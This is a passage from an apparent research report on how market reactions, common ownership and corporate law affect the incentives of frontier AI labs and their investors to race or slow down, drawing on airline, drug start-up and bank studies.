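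The results for bonds were clearer. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall came mainly around the 17 "faster" releases. To test whether the fall was due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Using a window of 15 trading days on either side of each date, and correcting for the number of bonds tested, they found a p-value of 0.039 for all releases and 0.007 for the faster ones. In the 30-day window, the result for all releases was not statistically significant.

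The fall in interest rates is puzzling. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or expect AI to kill them, so either belief should push rates up. In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi consider, the average AI release lowered investors' forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. They find these figures surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

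Yields may also have fallen for reasons that are less bad for shareholders. AI's gains may go to wealthy people who save most of them, which would push up demand for bonds. Or the people who buy bonds may expect AI to reduce their wages even as the economy grows. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, the newsletter thetwocents suggests that good news about AI may be compatible with falling yields. Andrews and Farboodi describe the same team's argument that growth from AI would make American government debt safer. They find no strong movement in the price of insurance against a US default, which counts against that argument. Whatever the cause, a fall of 0.1 percentage points in yield raises the price of a ten-year bond with no interim payments by about 1%, so a diversified investor who held such bonds gained slightly.

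AI news has a more visible effect on which companies do well. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) used records of 380 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) to measure weekly growth in AI use. They ranked companies by how closely their share prices had followed that growth. In the five days around a release by a frontier lab, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 1.7%, or by 0.9% after adjusting for other known influences on returns. An investor who owns both groups doesn't earn this difference, and it doesn't show whether their combined value rose.

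The sell-offs in software shares in 2026 show how much investors in other companies can lose when a lab advances. At the start of February, Anthropic released plug-ins that let its Claude Cowork tool do legal, sales and data work. Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026) put the loss at about $830 billion over six trading days. Nolan's *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, that same week, and that shares in the financial data company FactSet fell 10%. Still, $830 billion is only a little over 1% of the value of the American stock market.

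The fall in software stocks also didn't last. The S&P 500's software index fell more than 26% from late January to its low in April, but on October 6 it reached its highest level since November 2025, as Sunil (2026) reports in *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*. Analysts had raised their forecast of the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% to 20.6%. The recovery was uneven, and in June a software fund fell for nine days in a row, losing more than 16%, according to 华尔街见闻's *美国软件股二十年来最长连跌，AI扰动之忧再度来袭* (2026).

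Software and chip shares sometimes moved in opposite directions, which helps an investor who holds both. Another Chinese report, 财联社's *美股软件板块也将迎来“业绩大考” 夏季狂飙能否延续？* (2026), says an index of North American software shares rose 19% in the month or so after July 23, while the main index of chip shares fell 4.9%. Many traders had bet on chips and against software, and were losing on both bets.

Cheap competition seems to have been worse for the broad market than new products from the leading labs. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% around each release. Nvidia fell 17% around the release of DeepSeek R1, because the model's low reported costs made investors doubt future demand for chips. Kimi K3 was not especially cheap, and the largest losses were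 at rival Chinese labs, including 35% at Zhipu. Taboga argues that models like these redistribute profits within the industry more than they eliminate them. Other news also hit the market in both periods, including company earnings and, in 2026, renewed war between the US and Iran, so nobody can say how much of either 1.5% fall the model caused.

This evidence measures reactions to news, and that news may have added little to what investors already expected. Share prices in late 2026 reflected high expectations for AI, so a portfolio's value could depend heavily on AI even if no single release changed it much.

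### AI shares as insurance

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), most of which AI agents wrote from Chen's outline, argues that investors might pay high prices for AI shares because they fear AI. In the model, there is a small chance each year of a sudden leap in AI. The leap raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share, so the household ends up with 25% less. The dividends of listed AI companies then grow faster than the economy, so their shares pay out most when the household is worse off, as insurance does.

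With a 1% annual chance of such a leap, AI shares in the model trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. If one leap in five kills everybody, the figures fall to 20.5 and 12.0, because insurance is worthless if nobody is left to collect it. For the same reason, a high price for AI shares doesn't show that investors consider a catastrophe unlikely, since they may ignore an outcome in which no investment would pay.

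Public AI stocks give investors incomplete insurance because founders and early investors hold much of AI's value in private stakes. The listings of SpaceX and Anthropic in 2026 helped a little, though few of Anthropic's shares traded freely at first. In one of Chen's examples, a very cautious household would give up 1% of its consumption forever to stop AI, even though a good leap in AI is more than twice as likely as a bad one. The same household would let AI go ahead if it could buy into the private stakes. Chen warns that the general proposition behind this example is wrong as written and holds only if the model excludes extinction.

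Broader ownership may therefore remove an investor's reason to want one lab ahead of another, but it may also make the investor more willing to see all of them go fast.

### When slowing down pays

Whether a year's delay by every lab pays depends on how much of the portfolio is waiting for transformative AI. Call this fraction k. It includes the labs' profits and the gains at other companies, minus the losses from displacement. At a discount rate r, the delay costs the portfolio a fraction

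d = k · r/(1 + r)

Let q be the chance of catastrophe without the delay, and f the fraction of that risk which the extra year removes. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe then rises from 1 − q to 1 − q + fq. Slowing down pays if (1 − d)(1 − q + fq) is greater than 1 − q, which means

q > d / (d + f(1 − d))

The table gives the lowest risk at which the delay pays, at a discount rate of 5% a year.

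| Part of the portfolio that depends on AI (k) | Year removes 10% of the risk | Year removes 20% | Year removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 19.6% | 10.9% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 30.9% | 18.3% | 8.2% |

The fund in the founder-and-fund example is in the middle row, because its share of the prize was half its expected wealth. The index fund in the estimates of λ would be close to the top row, with about 8% of its expected wealth in the prize, although gains at its other companies would move it down the table. AI researchers' median estimates of the risk, 5% to 10%, are high enough to justify a year's delay everywhere in the top row, but in the middle row only if the year removes a large part of the danger.

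The hardest number to estimate is how much risk a year's delay would remove. Gan's model gives an optimistic estimate, in which a common rule that can delay arrival by up to 12 months cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. Scaling the same hazard down to a starting chance of 25% gives a fall to about 12%. At either level of risk, the delay would leave every investor in the table better off. But in Gan's model, a delay would raise the risk if labs learned nothing about safety in the meantime. A delay by American labs alone would also remove less risk, and might let a Chinese lab that the investor doesn't own win the race.

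A higher discount rate makes waiting more expensive. At 8%, the middle figure in the table rises from 10.9% to 16.1%. But if displacement and price competition cost the portfolio more than AI adds to it, k is negative, and the investor would want a delay even if AI posed no danger.

### Where investors and the public disagree

A diversified investor would also like the labs to stop competing on price, and this could be worth more to them than safety. Suppose, with invented figures, that investors as a group own $60 trillion of other companies and that the labs are worth $4 trillion if they compete. Racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a year's delay would halve it. If the labs formed a cartel to keep prices high, they would be worth $10 trillion, with the extra $6 trillion coming from households.

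| | Labs race | Labs take an extra year |
|---|---|---|
| Labs compete on price | $57.6 trillion | $60.6 trillion |
| Labs form a cartel | $63.0 trillion | $66.0 trillion |

Diversified investors would do best if the labs formed a cartel and slowed down, but they would prefer a cartel that kept moving fast to slower labs that still competed. If they could get only one concession from the labs' managers, they would choose higher prices. Merging the labs into one would also raise prices, and it would end the duplicated spending. The public would pay the higher prices, and most of the danger would remain unless the new owners also slowed down.

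The cartel is less attractive to diversified investors if they also own the companies that buy from the labs. If the whole $6 trillion came from those companies, the investors would gain nothing. Economists disagree about how much shared ownership reduces price competition in practice.

An investor's portfolio also leaves out most of what a catastrophe would destroy. The poorer half of American households own about 1% of the country's shares, and no portfolio includes the lives of people who own no shares. Workers' lost wages don't reduce a portfolio's value either. If the labs earn trillions by replacing white-collar workers, as abundanist reads SpaceX's forecast, shareholders gain what employees lose, and may want this to happen sooner than employees do.

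The public should not necessarily always want a slower pace than investors do, because a year's delay would also mean a year without new cures and cheaper services. Suppose transformative AI would immediately end all death from disease, accidents and old age, and that a catastrophe would kill everyone. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.7%. If we count only people alive today, a year's delay is worth it if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Counting future generations would lower that threshold a great deal, and it would also be lower if AI prevented fewer deaths.

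When the risk is small, an investor with half a portfolio that depends on AI benefits financially from a delay only if it cuts the risk by more than about 2.4 percentage points. A delay that cut the risk from 5% to 3.5% would save about 123 million lives on average, twice as many as would be lost because of it, but this investor would still vote against it on financial grounds. An investor with only 10% of a portfolio dependent on AI needs a cut of about 0.5 points and would vote for it.

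## How do rival firms behave in other industries when they share owners?

Nobody has measured whether common ownership, in which the same investors hold shares in competing firms, makes AI labs go slower or spend more on safety. Economists have looked for its effects on air fares, drug trials, patents and managers' pay, and their longest-running dispute is about air fares.

### Air fares

Each airline route is a separate market with public fare data, so researchers can compare routes where the airlines share many owners to routes where they share few. *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2017) makes this comparison for US domestic routes between 2001 and 2014.

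They started from the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which regulators use to measure how concentrated a market is. It is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. To this they added a term for shared owners:

Σ sⱼ · sₖ · λⱼₖ

Here sⱼ and sₖ are the market shares of two different airlines on a route, and λⱼₖ is the weight that airline j gives to airline k's profits. This is the same rival weight as before, applied to a whole company. The sum counts each pair of airlines twice, once in each direction. Azar and colleagues assume that managers weight each shareholder's interests by its votes, so an airline's λ is high if the investors with most of its votes also own a lot of its rival.

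Suppose two airlines split a route evenly, so the ordinary index is 0.5. If each has a λ of 0.5, shared ownership adds 0.25. If each has a λ of 1, it adds 0.5, which brings the total to 1, the same as for a monopoly.

On this measure, shared ownership added more than ten times the concentration that American merger guidelines presumed likely to increase market power. Fares on the average route were about 3% to 7% higher than they would have been with separate owners, which is a large difference in an industry whose average net profit margin was 4% in 2015. Routes on which shared ownership rose also lost passengers, whereas they would have gained passengers if investors had just bought into airlines whose routes were about to get busier.

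The fund manager BlackRock's 2009 takeover of a competitor, Barclays Global Investors, provided a cleaner test. Airline shares were a small part of what either firm held, so the deal probably had nothing to do with expected fares, but it increased shared ownership on some routes more than on others. Fares rose more on the routes where shared ownership increased more. Azar and colleagues estimate that the takeover raised fares by about half a percent, and that shared ownership as a whole raised them by 10% to 12%. For the larger estimate, they assume that the relationship they found for a small change in ownership also holds for one at least twenty times as big.

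In *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022) argue that the measure of common ownership is linked to fares because of the market shares in its formula, not because of who owns the airlines. The measure still predicted fares when they combined real market shares with made-up owners, but not when they used real owners and froze market shares at one quarter's level.

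*A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry"* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2022), the original team's reply, argues that freezing market shares causes errors when airlines enter or leave a route. If one of three airlines with equal shares leaves, Dennis and colleagues set its share to zero but keep the other two at a third, so the shares no longer add up to 100%. Their measure of shared ownership then falls by two-thirds, even if the remaining airlines have the same owners as before. Fares probably rise on a route that loses an airline, so this error could hide a real effect of shared ownership on fares.

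The reply looks right on this point, and the arithmetic is easy to check. Azar and colleagues then built a version that uses only changes in ownership among airlines that stayed on a route from one quarter to the next, and this version did predict fares. They estimate that a 0.1 increase in the average λ is associated with fares 0.6% to 0.85% higher.

Two other objections concern who influences an airline. At least one major carrier was operating in bankruptcy in half of the quarters studied, and shareholders of a bankrupt company may lose control of it. When Dennis and colleagues allowed for that, the link between common ownership and fares became much weaker. Tecu (2021), in *“Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership” at Seven Years*, answers that the link becomes stronger when the bankruptcies are left out. The second objection, about votes, is harder to answer. Dennis and colleagues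 found no statistically significant link when they assumed that shareholders influence managers mainly by threatening to sell their shares, rather than by voting.

Shared ownership probably raised air fares, but the estimated size of the effect depends too much on how researchers measure owners' influence to apply to another industry.

Tecu also describes work by José Azar and Xavier Vives, which found that fares were higher when airlines shared owners with each other and lower when they shared owners with companies in other industries. This fits the earlier point that a cartel of AI labs would be worth less to an investor who also owned the labs' customers. A venture fund with stakes in several labs and little else would have more reason to want high prices than a pension fund would.

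### Drug start-ups

Drug development resembles the AI race more than air travel does. Several companies spend heavily on similar research, the first to finish has an advantage, and the same venture capital firms often back more than one of them. *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (Taylor, Li and Liu, 2023) studied what these investors do when one start-up falls behind. Wharton's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, reports that the sample covered 1,045 projects in Phase I, the first stage of human trials, at 481 American start-ups with 764 venture investors. About 39% of the start-ups shared an investor with a close competitor.

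The study finds that when a competitor makes progress on a similar drug, a start-up is less likely to advance its own project or get more venture funding if the two share an investor. In 2012 the venture firm NEA had invested in Intarcia and Rhythm, two Boston start-ups that were both testing obesity drugs. By that December, Rhythm's drug had moved to Phase II. NEA stopped funding Intarcia, which switched from obesity to diabetes.

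Taylor and colleagues find signs of two motives. The effect is stronger where research costs more, which suggests that investors want to avoid paying for the same work twice. It is also stronger where the drugs are technologically similar and already faced little competition, which suggests that investors want market power for the surviving drug. Drug categories with more shared ownership produced more approved drugs per dollar of funding, though the researchers don't claim that shared ownership was the cause.

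Another possible explanation is that the investor stops funding the lagging start-up because its drug is hopeless. An investor with money in both start-ups knows more than an outsider does about how they compare. Other venture firms often don't replace the missing money, perhaps because they take the investor's departure as a bad sign. The results are stronger for investors with larger stakes, which fits the portfolio explanation, but a larger stake also gives an investor more power to end a project for any reason.

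This is the best evidence that shared owners can reduce the number of companies in a research race, but it concerns the company in second place. NEA had no reason to want Rhythm to slow down. If an investor with stakes in three AI labs shut down the weakest, the other two might slow down a little, as labs do in Gan's model when there are fewer of them. They might also get the money that the third lab would have spent.

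The same investors may also have enlarged the race by funding more competitors. Knowledge at Wharton describes a "horse race" strategy in which a venture firm backs close competitors until one pulls ahead, then stops funding the rest. Grennan and Lowry (2024), in *How Common Venture Capital Investors Are Reshaping the Startup Landscape*, report that the share of start-ups that had an investor in common with a competitor rose from under 10% in 1995 to over 50% in 2018, and that these start-ups raise more money and fail less often.

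Leccese studies venture firms with stakes in competing start-ups and finds that the start-ups they fund second raise more capital and are more likely to get another round. The start-ups they fund first tend to be at a disadvantage unless both investments came in the same year. Investors who backed OpenAI first and Anthropic later could therefore have sped up the AI race by giving Anthropic the means to catch up.

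### When shared owners want more research

In economic theory, whether shared owners reduce research depends on spillovers, meaning how much of one firm's discovery its rivals can use. *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (López and Vives, 2016) models firms that spend money on research to cut their costs.

The main forces fit in one expression. Suppose n similar firms each sell q units, and research that cuts one firm's cost by $1 a unit cuts each rival's cost by β dollars. A firm with a rival weight of λ then values the discovery at

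q · (1 + λβ(n − 1))

Shared ownership raises the part in brackets, because the firm now counts some of its rivals' savings. But it also tends to lower q, the amount the firm sells. Firms that care about one another's profits sell less to keep prices up, which makes each cost saving worth less to them.

Suppose there are five firms with a λ of 0.25, and shared ownership leads each to sell 20% less. If half of every cost saving spills over to each rival, the bracket is 1.5, and the discovery is worth 20% more to the firm than under separate ownership (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2). If only a tenth spills over, the bracket is 1.1, and the discovery is worth 12% less (0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88).

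In López and Vives's full model, more ownership overlap reduces both research and output when spillovers are low, and increases both when they are high. When spillovers are in between, more overlap raises research but lowers output. This holds for most ordinary shapes of demand. Overlap can benefit society only if spillovers are large enough, and the best amount of overlap rises with the number of firms.

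Shared ownership should affect two kinds of AI research differently. A method for making models safer can help every lab that copies it and takes few customers from anyone, so shared owners should want to pay for more of it. Research that makes a model more capable takes customers from rivals, so shared owners should want less of it, unless rivals can quickly copy the results. In that case, shared owners might want more of it, and transformative AI could arrive sooner. This is a realistic possibility because ideas do move between labs.

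Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2024), in *Innovation*, looked for this pattern among listed American companies by measuring how closely two companies' patents overlap and how closely their products compete. IBM and Intel, for example, score 0.76 for technology and 0.01 for products, while IBM and Apple score 0.64 and 0.65. Shared ownership went with more research spending and more valuable patents when companies had similar technology, and with less spending and less valuable patents when they sold similar products. More shared ownership went with less innovation at about half of the companies and with more at the other half.

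They then used BlackRock's 2009 takeover to test whether shared ownership causes changes in innovation. They found limited evidence that it increases patenting among companies with related technology, and no robust evidence that it reduces innovation between direct competitors. AI labs use similar methods and sell similar products, so they look more like IBM and Apple than like IBM and Intel. The two effects would work in opposite directions for them, and we can't tell from this study which would be larger.

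A third study also counts against the idea that shared owners slow rivals down. In *Common Institutional Ownership and Product Market Threats*, Kini, Lee and Shen used several mergers between financial institutions as the airline study used BlackRock's. Companies whose shared ownership increased generally then developed more products and invested more, and their markets became more competitive.

### How owners' wishes reach managers

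A fund manager is unlikely to ask an airline to raise fares on a particular route, such as Atlanta to Boston. Tecu argues that fund managers don't need to, because a general preference for less competition is enough, and owners can express it in several ways.

The simplest way for shared owners to weaken competition is to do nothing. Azar and colleagues point out that managers may prefer a "quiet life" to working hard to take customers from rivals. Activist hedge funds with large stakes in one company have successfully pushed managers to compete harder. Diversified funds have little reason to do this, so managers face less pressure as these funds replace concentrated owners.

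Executive pay can also weaken competition between companies that share owners. In *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives*, Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2017) find that executives' rewards depend less on their own company's performance where shared ownership is higher. They found this both by comparing companies over time and by comparing companies affected by a change in ownership with unaffected ones. An executive who gains little from cutting costs will cut them less, which makes the company a weaker competitor. Investors who own shares only in that company would lose money as a result, but those who also own its rivals recover some of the loss through them.

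Shareholders would struggle to use either method on an AI lab's founder. Each Anthropic co-founder already owns enough stock to gain about $18 million for every $1 billion added to the company's value. A board could make a new executive's pay less dependent on the company's performance, but it can't take back a founder's shares. Founders with that much at stake also don't need an activist to push them.

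Putting less pressure on managers would be an unreliable way to make AI safer. They might release models more slowly, but they might also put less effort into testing them.

Some shared owners try to influence competition directly. Tecu notes that the US Department of Justice has investigated airline earnings calls on which investors urged "capacity discipline", meaning fewer seats for sale. The Japanese company SoftBank deliberately took large stakes in competing ride-hailing companies through its Vision Fund and, according to press coverage that Antón and colleagues cite in their innovation study, used its influence to reduce competition between them. SoftBank is a better model than an index fund for what a determined investor in several AI labs might attempt, though antitrust law limits how far such an investor could go.

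### Diversified owners and risk

Diversification doesn't make an investor cautious about everything. Faccio, Marchica and Mura (2011), in *Large Shareholder Diversification and Corporate Risk-Taking*, used Amadeus, a database of private and listed European companies, to work out what else each company's large shareholders owned. Companies with diversified large shareholders made riskier investments than those with undiversified ones.

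Suppose, for example, that a company can take on a project with an even chance of raising its value by 60% or cutting it by 50%, an average gain of 5%. An owner with 90% of their wealth in the company would become either 54% richer or 45% poorer, and many people would refuse that gamble. A fund that owns a hundred such companies, each with its own unrelated project, can be fairly confident of gaining around 5% overall, so it would want all the projects to go ahead.

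A danger that would destroy all hundred companies at once doesn't average out like this, and the fund would oppose it for the same reason the fund with stakes in three labs opposed speeding up. Diversifying therefore shifts an owner's main worry from the ruin of one company to losses that hit every company together. Faccio and colleagues' finding concerns ordinary business risk, most of which a portfolio can absorb, so it doesn't contradict the argument that a diversified investor would want AI labs to avoid a catastrophe.

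The payoff formula leaves out how cautious an owner is. The founder in the first example cared only about the average result and would accept up to 10.3 percentage points of added risk. If the founder is instead cautious, so that four times as much money is worth only twice as much to them, the limit falls to about 6.1 points. This founder would still speed up in the example, where doing so adds 1 point of risk. But when the only danger is to the company, the cautious founder has a reason for restraint that a diversified owner lacks.

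Diversified owners could even make a lab spend faster. Anthropic's computing commitments of roughly $800 billion might bankrupt it if revenue fell short. That should worry someone with $20 billion in the company more than an index fund, which would lose only a small part of its portfolio.

Evidence on controlling shareholders who sold stock but kept their votes fits this concern. In Dharmapala and Khanna's example, doing this leads a founder to show restraint. But in *Large shareholder diversification, corporate risk taking*, Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka found that when companies changed to unequal voting rights and insiders then sold a sizeable part of their stock, the companies increased their capital spending. Both could be right, because Dharmapala and Khanna predict restraint only where a company harms the rest of the market, and most capital spending does not. A lab founder who diversified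 might build data centres faster and still take more care to avoid catastrophe.

Banks are a different case because shareholders keep the gains if a gamble succeeds, but if the bank fails, they lose only what they invested, and depositors or the government cover the remaining losses. Managers may be more careful because they could lose their jobs. *Bank Governance, Regulation, and Risk Taking* (Laeven and Levine, 2009) finds that banks take more risk when shareholders have more power relative to managers. An earlier version, *Corporate Governance, Regulation, and Bank Risk Taking* (Laeven and Levine, 2006), attributes this to large owners with substantial claims on a bank's profits.

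Laeven and Levine measured owners' power and Faccio and colleagues measured how diversified owners were, so the two results don't conflict. Powerful owners can have all their wealth in one bank and still take big risks with it if other people cover enough of the losses. AI labs are similar, because in a catastrophe the public could lose far more than a lab's shareholders have at stake.

Laeven and Levine find that the same regulation can increase risk at one bank and reduce it at another, depending on how concentrated each bank's ownership is. A summary of the research on VoxEU, an economics website, gives the example of a ban on selling insurance or trading securities, which is meant to make banks safer. The ban also makes a bank less valuable to own, which can make its owners more willing to take risks.

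### What is different about AI labs

Few firms compete in frontier AI, which should make shared ownership matter more. The link between shared ownership and air fares was stronger on concentrated routes. In an earlier summary of the drug study by Li, Liu and Taylor, the anticompetitive effects are limited to markets with few competitors and to venture firms with larger stakes.

The second condition is a problem, because most investors who hold both OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of either. They also don't control the labs' funding the way NEA controlled the funding of a start-up in early trials. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the two labs came to need more capital than many venture firms could provide. In 2024 Menlo Ventures had to pool money from many small investors in a $750 million vehicle to invest more in Anthropic. That sum is about 0.5% of the $141 billion Anthropic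 had raised by late October 2026, so a venture firm that withheld that much now would hardly slow the company.

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have more power over the labs. According to the Inquirer, each has a stake in both labs and has signed large contracts to supply them with cloud computing or chips. These companies could slow a lab far more by refusing to supply it than by refusing to invest in it, but they would also lose sales.

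Another difference is that shareholders can see the losses in the airline and drug studies. When one airline cuts its fares, its rivals' revenue falls within months. The danger that one lab adds for everyone else appears in no company's accounts until a catastrophe happens, and the lives lost would never appear there. These studies test only whether shared owners care about one company taking profits from another, not whether they would restrain a company to reduce a danger of that kind.

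The evidence from other industries supports about half of what the argument for shared ownership needs. In the version of Gan's model with shared owners, a λ of 0.25 lowers the hurdle from 8.25% to 4.25% a month. This assumes that owners count both the prize that rivals lose and the safety that rivals gain. If they counted only the lost prize, as the evidence would support, the hurdle would be 6.4%.

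Founders make the largest difference. The method in the airline study can give small shareholders a lot of influence, but only if nobody else has a large stake. Suppose a fund owns 5% of each of two companies, and the rest of each company belongs to people who own 0.1% each and have no stake in the other. If managers weigh shareholders by their votes, each company's λ is 0.72, because the fund is by far the largest owner. If a founder with 20% replaces 200 of the small shareholders in one company, that company's λ falls to 0.06, even though the fund still owns 5%.

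Even 0.06 may be too high for companies where a founder has most of the votes, such as Meta and SpaceX. The formula gives every shareholder some influence in proportion to its votes, but managers at these companies could ignore the fund completely.

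## Who decides how fast a lab goes, and is money the reason?

Diversified investors could own most of every frontier lab and still have no effect on how fast the labs go. Their ownership would matter only if the people who run each lab acted on those investors' interests, and corporate law doesn't require that. Those people may also be racing for reasons unrelated to their own shares, in which case new owners would make little difference.

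### Directors serve one company

Many large American companies, including Meta, are incorporated in Delaware, whose Court of Chancery hears many of the most important disputes about directors' duties. James McRitchie, a shareholder, sued Meta's directors there in 2022, arguing that they had a duty to protect his other investments too. The judge's opinion, *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), sets out his argument. Directors owe duties to the company and its stockholders. Prudent stockholders diversify, and a diversified portfolio rises and falls with the whole economy. Directors should therefore run the company in the way that is best for the economy.

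McRitchie also claimed that Meta's directors had a conflict of interest, because they owned a lot of Meta stock while most of its public shareholders were diversified institutions. Mark Zuckerberg's stake was worth about $67.6 billion. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware judges normally leave an informed and honest decision alone, even if it turns out badly, but directors with a conflict may have to prove that the decision was entirely fair. McRitchie wanted Meta's directors to face that test for putting engagement ahead of users' safety.

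Laster dismissed the case. He held that "stockholders" in the standard phrase "the corporation and its stockholders" means people who have invested in that corporation, and that directors owe them a duty only with respect to that investment. Delaware's Supreme Court had assumed this in many cases, and a lower court couldn't overrule it. McRitchie had suggested trying the new duty only at companies large enough to affect the whole economy, which would probably have included the frontier labs, but Laster rejected that too.

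In the ruling, Laster also gives a practical reason for leaving externalities to other laws. Companies can choose which state to incorporate in, so if Delaware used its corporate law to restrain them, those that objected would incorporate elsewhere (quoted in *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities*, 2024).

A company can still adopt the duty McRitchie wanted by writing it into its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the company. An amendment normally needs the board's approval and a majority of the votes. At Meta, Zuckerberg would have to vote for it, so this option is useful mainly at a lab whose controller already wants restraint.

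### What directors are free to do

*Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes* accepts that courts can't force directors to protect shareholders' other investments, but argues that directors may choose to. Delaware courts already let companies serve a controller's outside interests. In *Sinclair Oil v. Levien* (1971), a parent company took almost all the profits of its Venezuelan subsidiary as dividends, partly to invest elsewhere, and the subsidiary lost the chance to expand. The court allowed this because the other shareholders received the same dividend per share. If a board can consider a controller's plans to invest elsewhere, it should also be able to consider diversified shareholders' other investments.

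Diversified shareholders already influence companies in less obvious ways. For example, boards usually avoid buying unrelated businesses to protect the company, because shareholders can diversify more cheaply on their own. Gordon (2023), in *Systematic Stewardship*, therefore objects that a "single firm focus" no longer describes how law and business work.

The case for considering the whole portfolio is strongest when one company can damage the entire economy. Armour and Gordon make this case for large banks in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value*. A bank's failure can spread to other banks and cut off credit to ordinary companies, so a shareholder who owns the whole market loses far more than the value of the bank's stock, and would want the bank to take less risk than would maximise its share price. Lawsuits don't make the bank bear these losses, because courts generally don't award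 damages for purely financial losses of this kind, and a bankrupt bank couldn't pay them anyway. Regulation helps, but managers who are paid to raise the share price have a reason to lobby against it.

Armour and Gordon propose making bank directors and executives liable to their own bank when their misconduct contributes to large losses. Shareholders could then sue on the bank's behalf before it failed. The same rule might make a lab's directors more careful about accidents that cost the lab a few billion dollars. It would do less to prevent a catastrophe, because there might be nobody left afterwards to bring a lawsuit.

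In *Systemic Stewardship*, Gordon (2022) argues that reducing economy-wide risk avoids the usual objection to common ownership, because employees and consumers benefit along with shareholders. They would also benefit from a safer AI race, but not from an AI cartel.

### Would index funds use their votes?

Climate change suggests how far diversified investors might go. Condon supposes that the fund manager BlackRock made Chevron and Exxon each cut emissions by 40%, and that their share prices fell by 20%. BlackRock's funds would lose $6.3 billion on the two oil companies but avoid $9.7 billion of climate damage to the rest of their holdings. The calculation is deliberately simple, but investors have pressed companies to cut emissions. By 2019, 360 investors with $34 trillion between them had pledged to seek long-term emissions targets from companies. Companies often give in before a vote.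 Shareholders withdrew 39 climate proposals that year, many because the company had agreed to act.

Neither oil company has a controlling founder, but many other companies do. *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023) examines 253 coal, oil and gas companies in a broad world index. Companies in which insiders owned more than 5% of the shares made up two-thirds of the group by value. Outside the US, Canada and Britain, companies in which insiders owned more than 20% made up 94%. A founder or other large shareholder had a significant stake in half of the 20 largest companies in the S&P 500 (Tallarita, 2021). Dharmapala and Khanna conclude that controlling shareholders typically have weak financial reasons to limit harm to others, and that governments therefore need to regulate that harm.

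Fund managers also have little reason to spend money on influencing companies. Suppose a manager charges 0.05% a year on a $1 trillion fund. If it persuaded the labs to be safer and this raised the fund's value by 1%, its investors would gain $10 billion, but the manager would collect only $5 million more in annual fees. Rival managers' funds would rise too, even though those managers paid nothing for the campaign. One manager may also run funds whose investors have conflicting interests, such as a technology fund that would lose if the labs slowed down and a broad fund that would gain.

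This may be why *Who's Paying Attention* (Gilje, Gormley and Levit, 2018) found that managers' reasons to consider other companies had grown far less than the overlap in ownership. The paper's measure allows for investors who don't notice whether a company's decisions help the rest of their portfolio.

One of Tallarita's objections, that investors value the distant future less than society arguably should, is much weaker for AI. A fund that owned 1% of the economy would pay $777 million in 2021 to prevent a $1 trillion climate loss in 2150 if it discounted at 2% a year, but only $1.6 million at the 7% typical of the stock market. If an AI catastrophe were five years away, raising the discount rate from 2% to 7% would reduce what the fund would pay by only about a fifth.

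### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a type of company whose directors don't have to put shareholders first. Delaware law requires the directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation. If Anthropic's directors delayed a model for safety and lost money, a shareholder would find it very hard to win a lawsuit over the decision.

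Someone who thought Anthropic was moving too fast would find it just as hard. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so members of the public can't, however much danger they face. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The court also accepts any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could have made, and owning stock in the company doesn't by itself make a director interested.

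OpenAI's directors are under a stricter rule. When they decide matters of safety and security, they may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, under terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025. How much this restrains the company depends on which decisions count as safety and security matters. Deciding whether to release a dangerous model clearly counts, but deciding to spend another $100 billion on chips could be treated as ordinary business.

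Directors also need the cooperation of people they can't easily replace. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within days. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues from this episode that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people. They limited the power of ordinary shareholders but left a great deal with "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who also have a claim on the profits. Several hundred OpenAI employees overruled the board by acting together, though any one of them has almost no influence over the company.

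### OpenAI's conditions for investors

When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, it asked investors not to back five rivals: Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, Perplexity and Glean. Altman later testified that this was not a ban. But investors who received OpenAI's confidential information had been told they would lose access to it if they made "non-passive" investments in competitors. Many of OpenAI's backers invested in Anthropic anyway.

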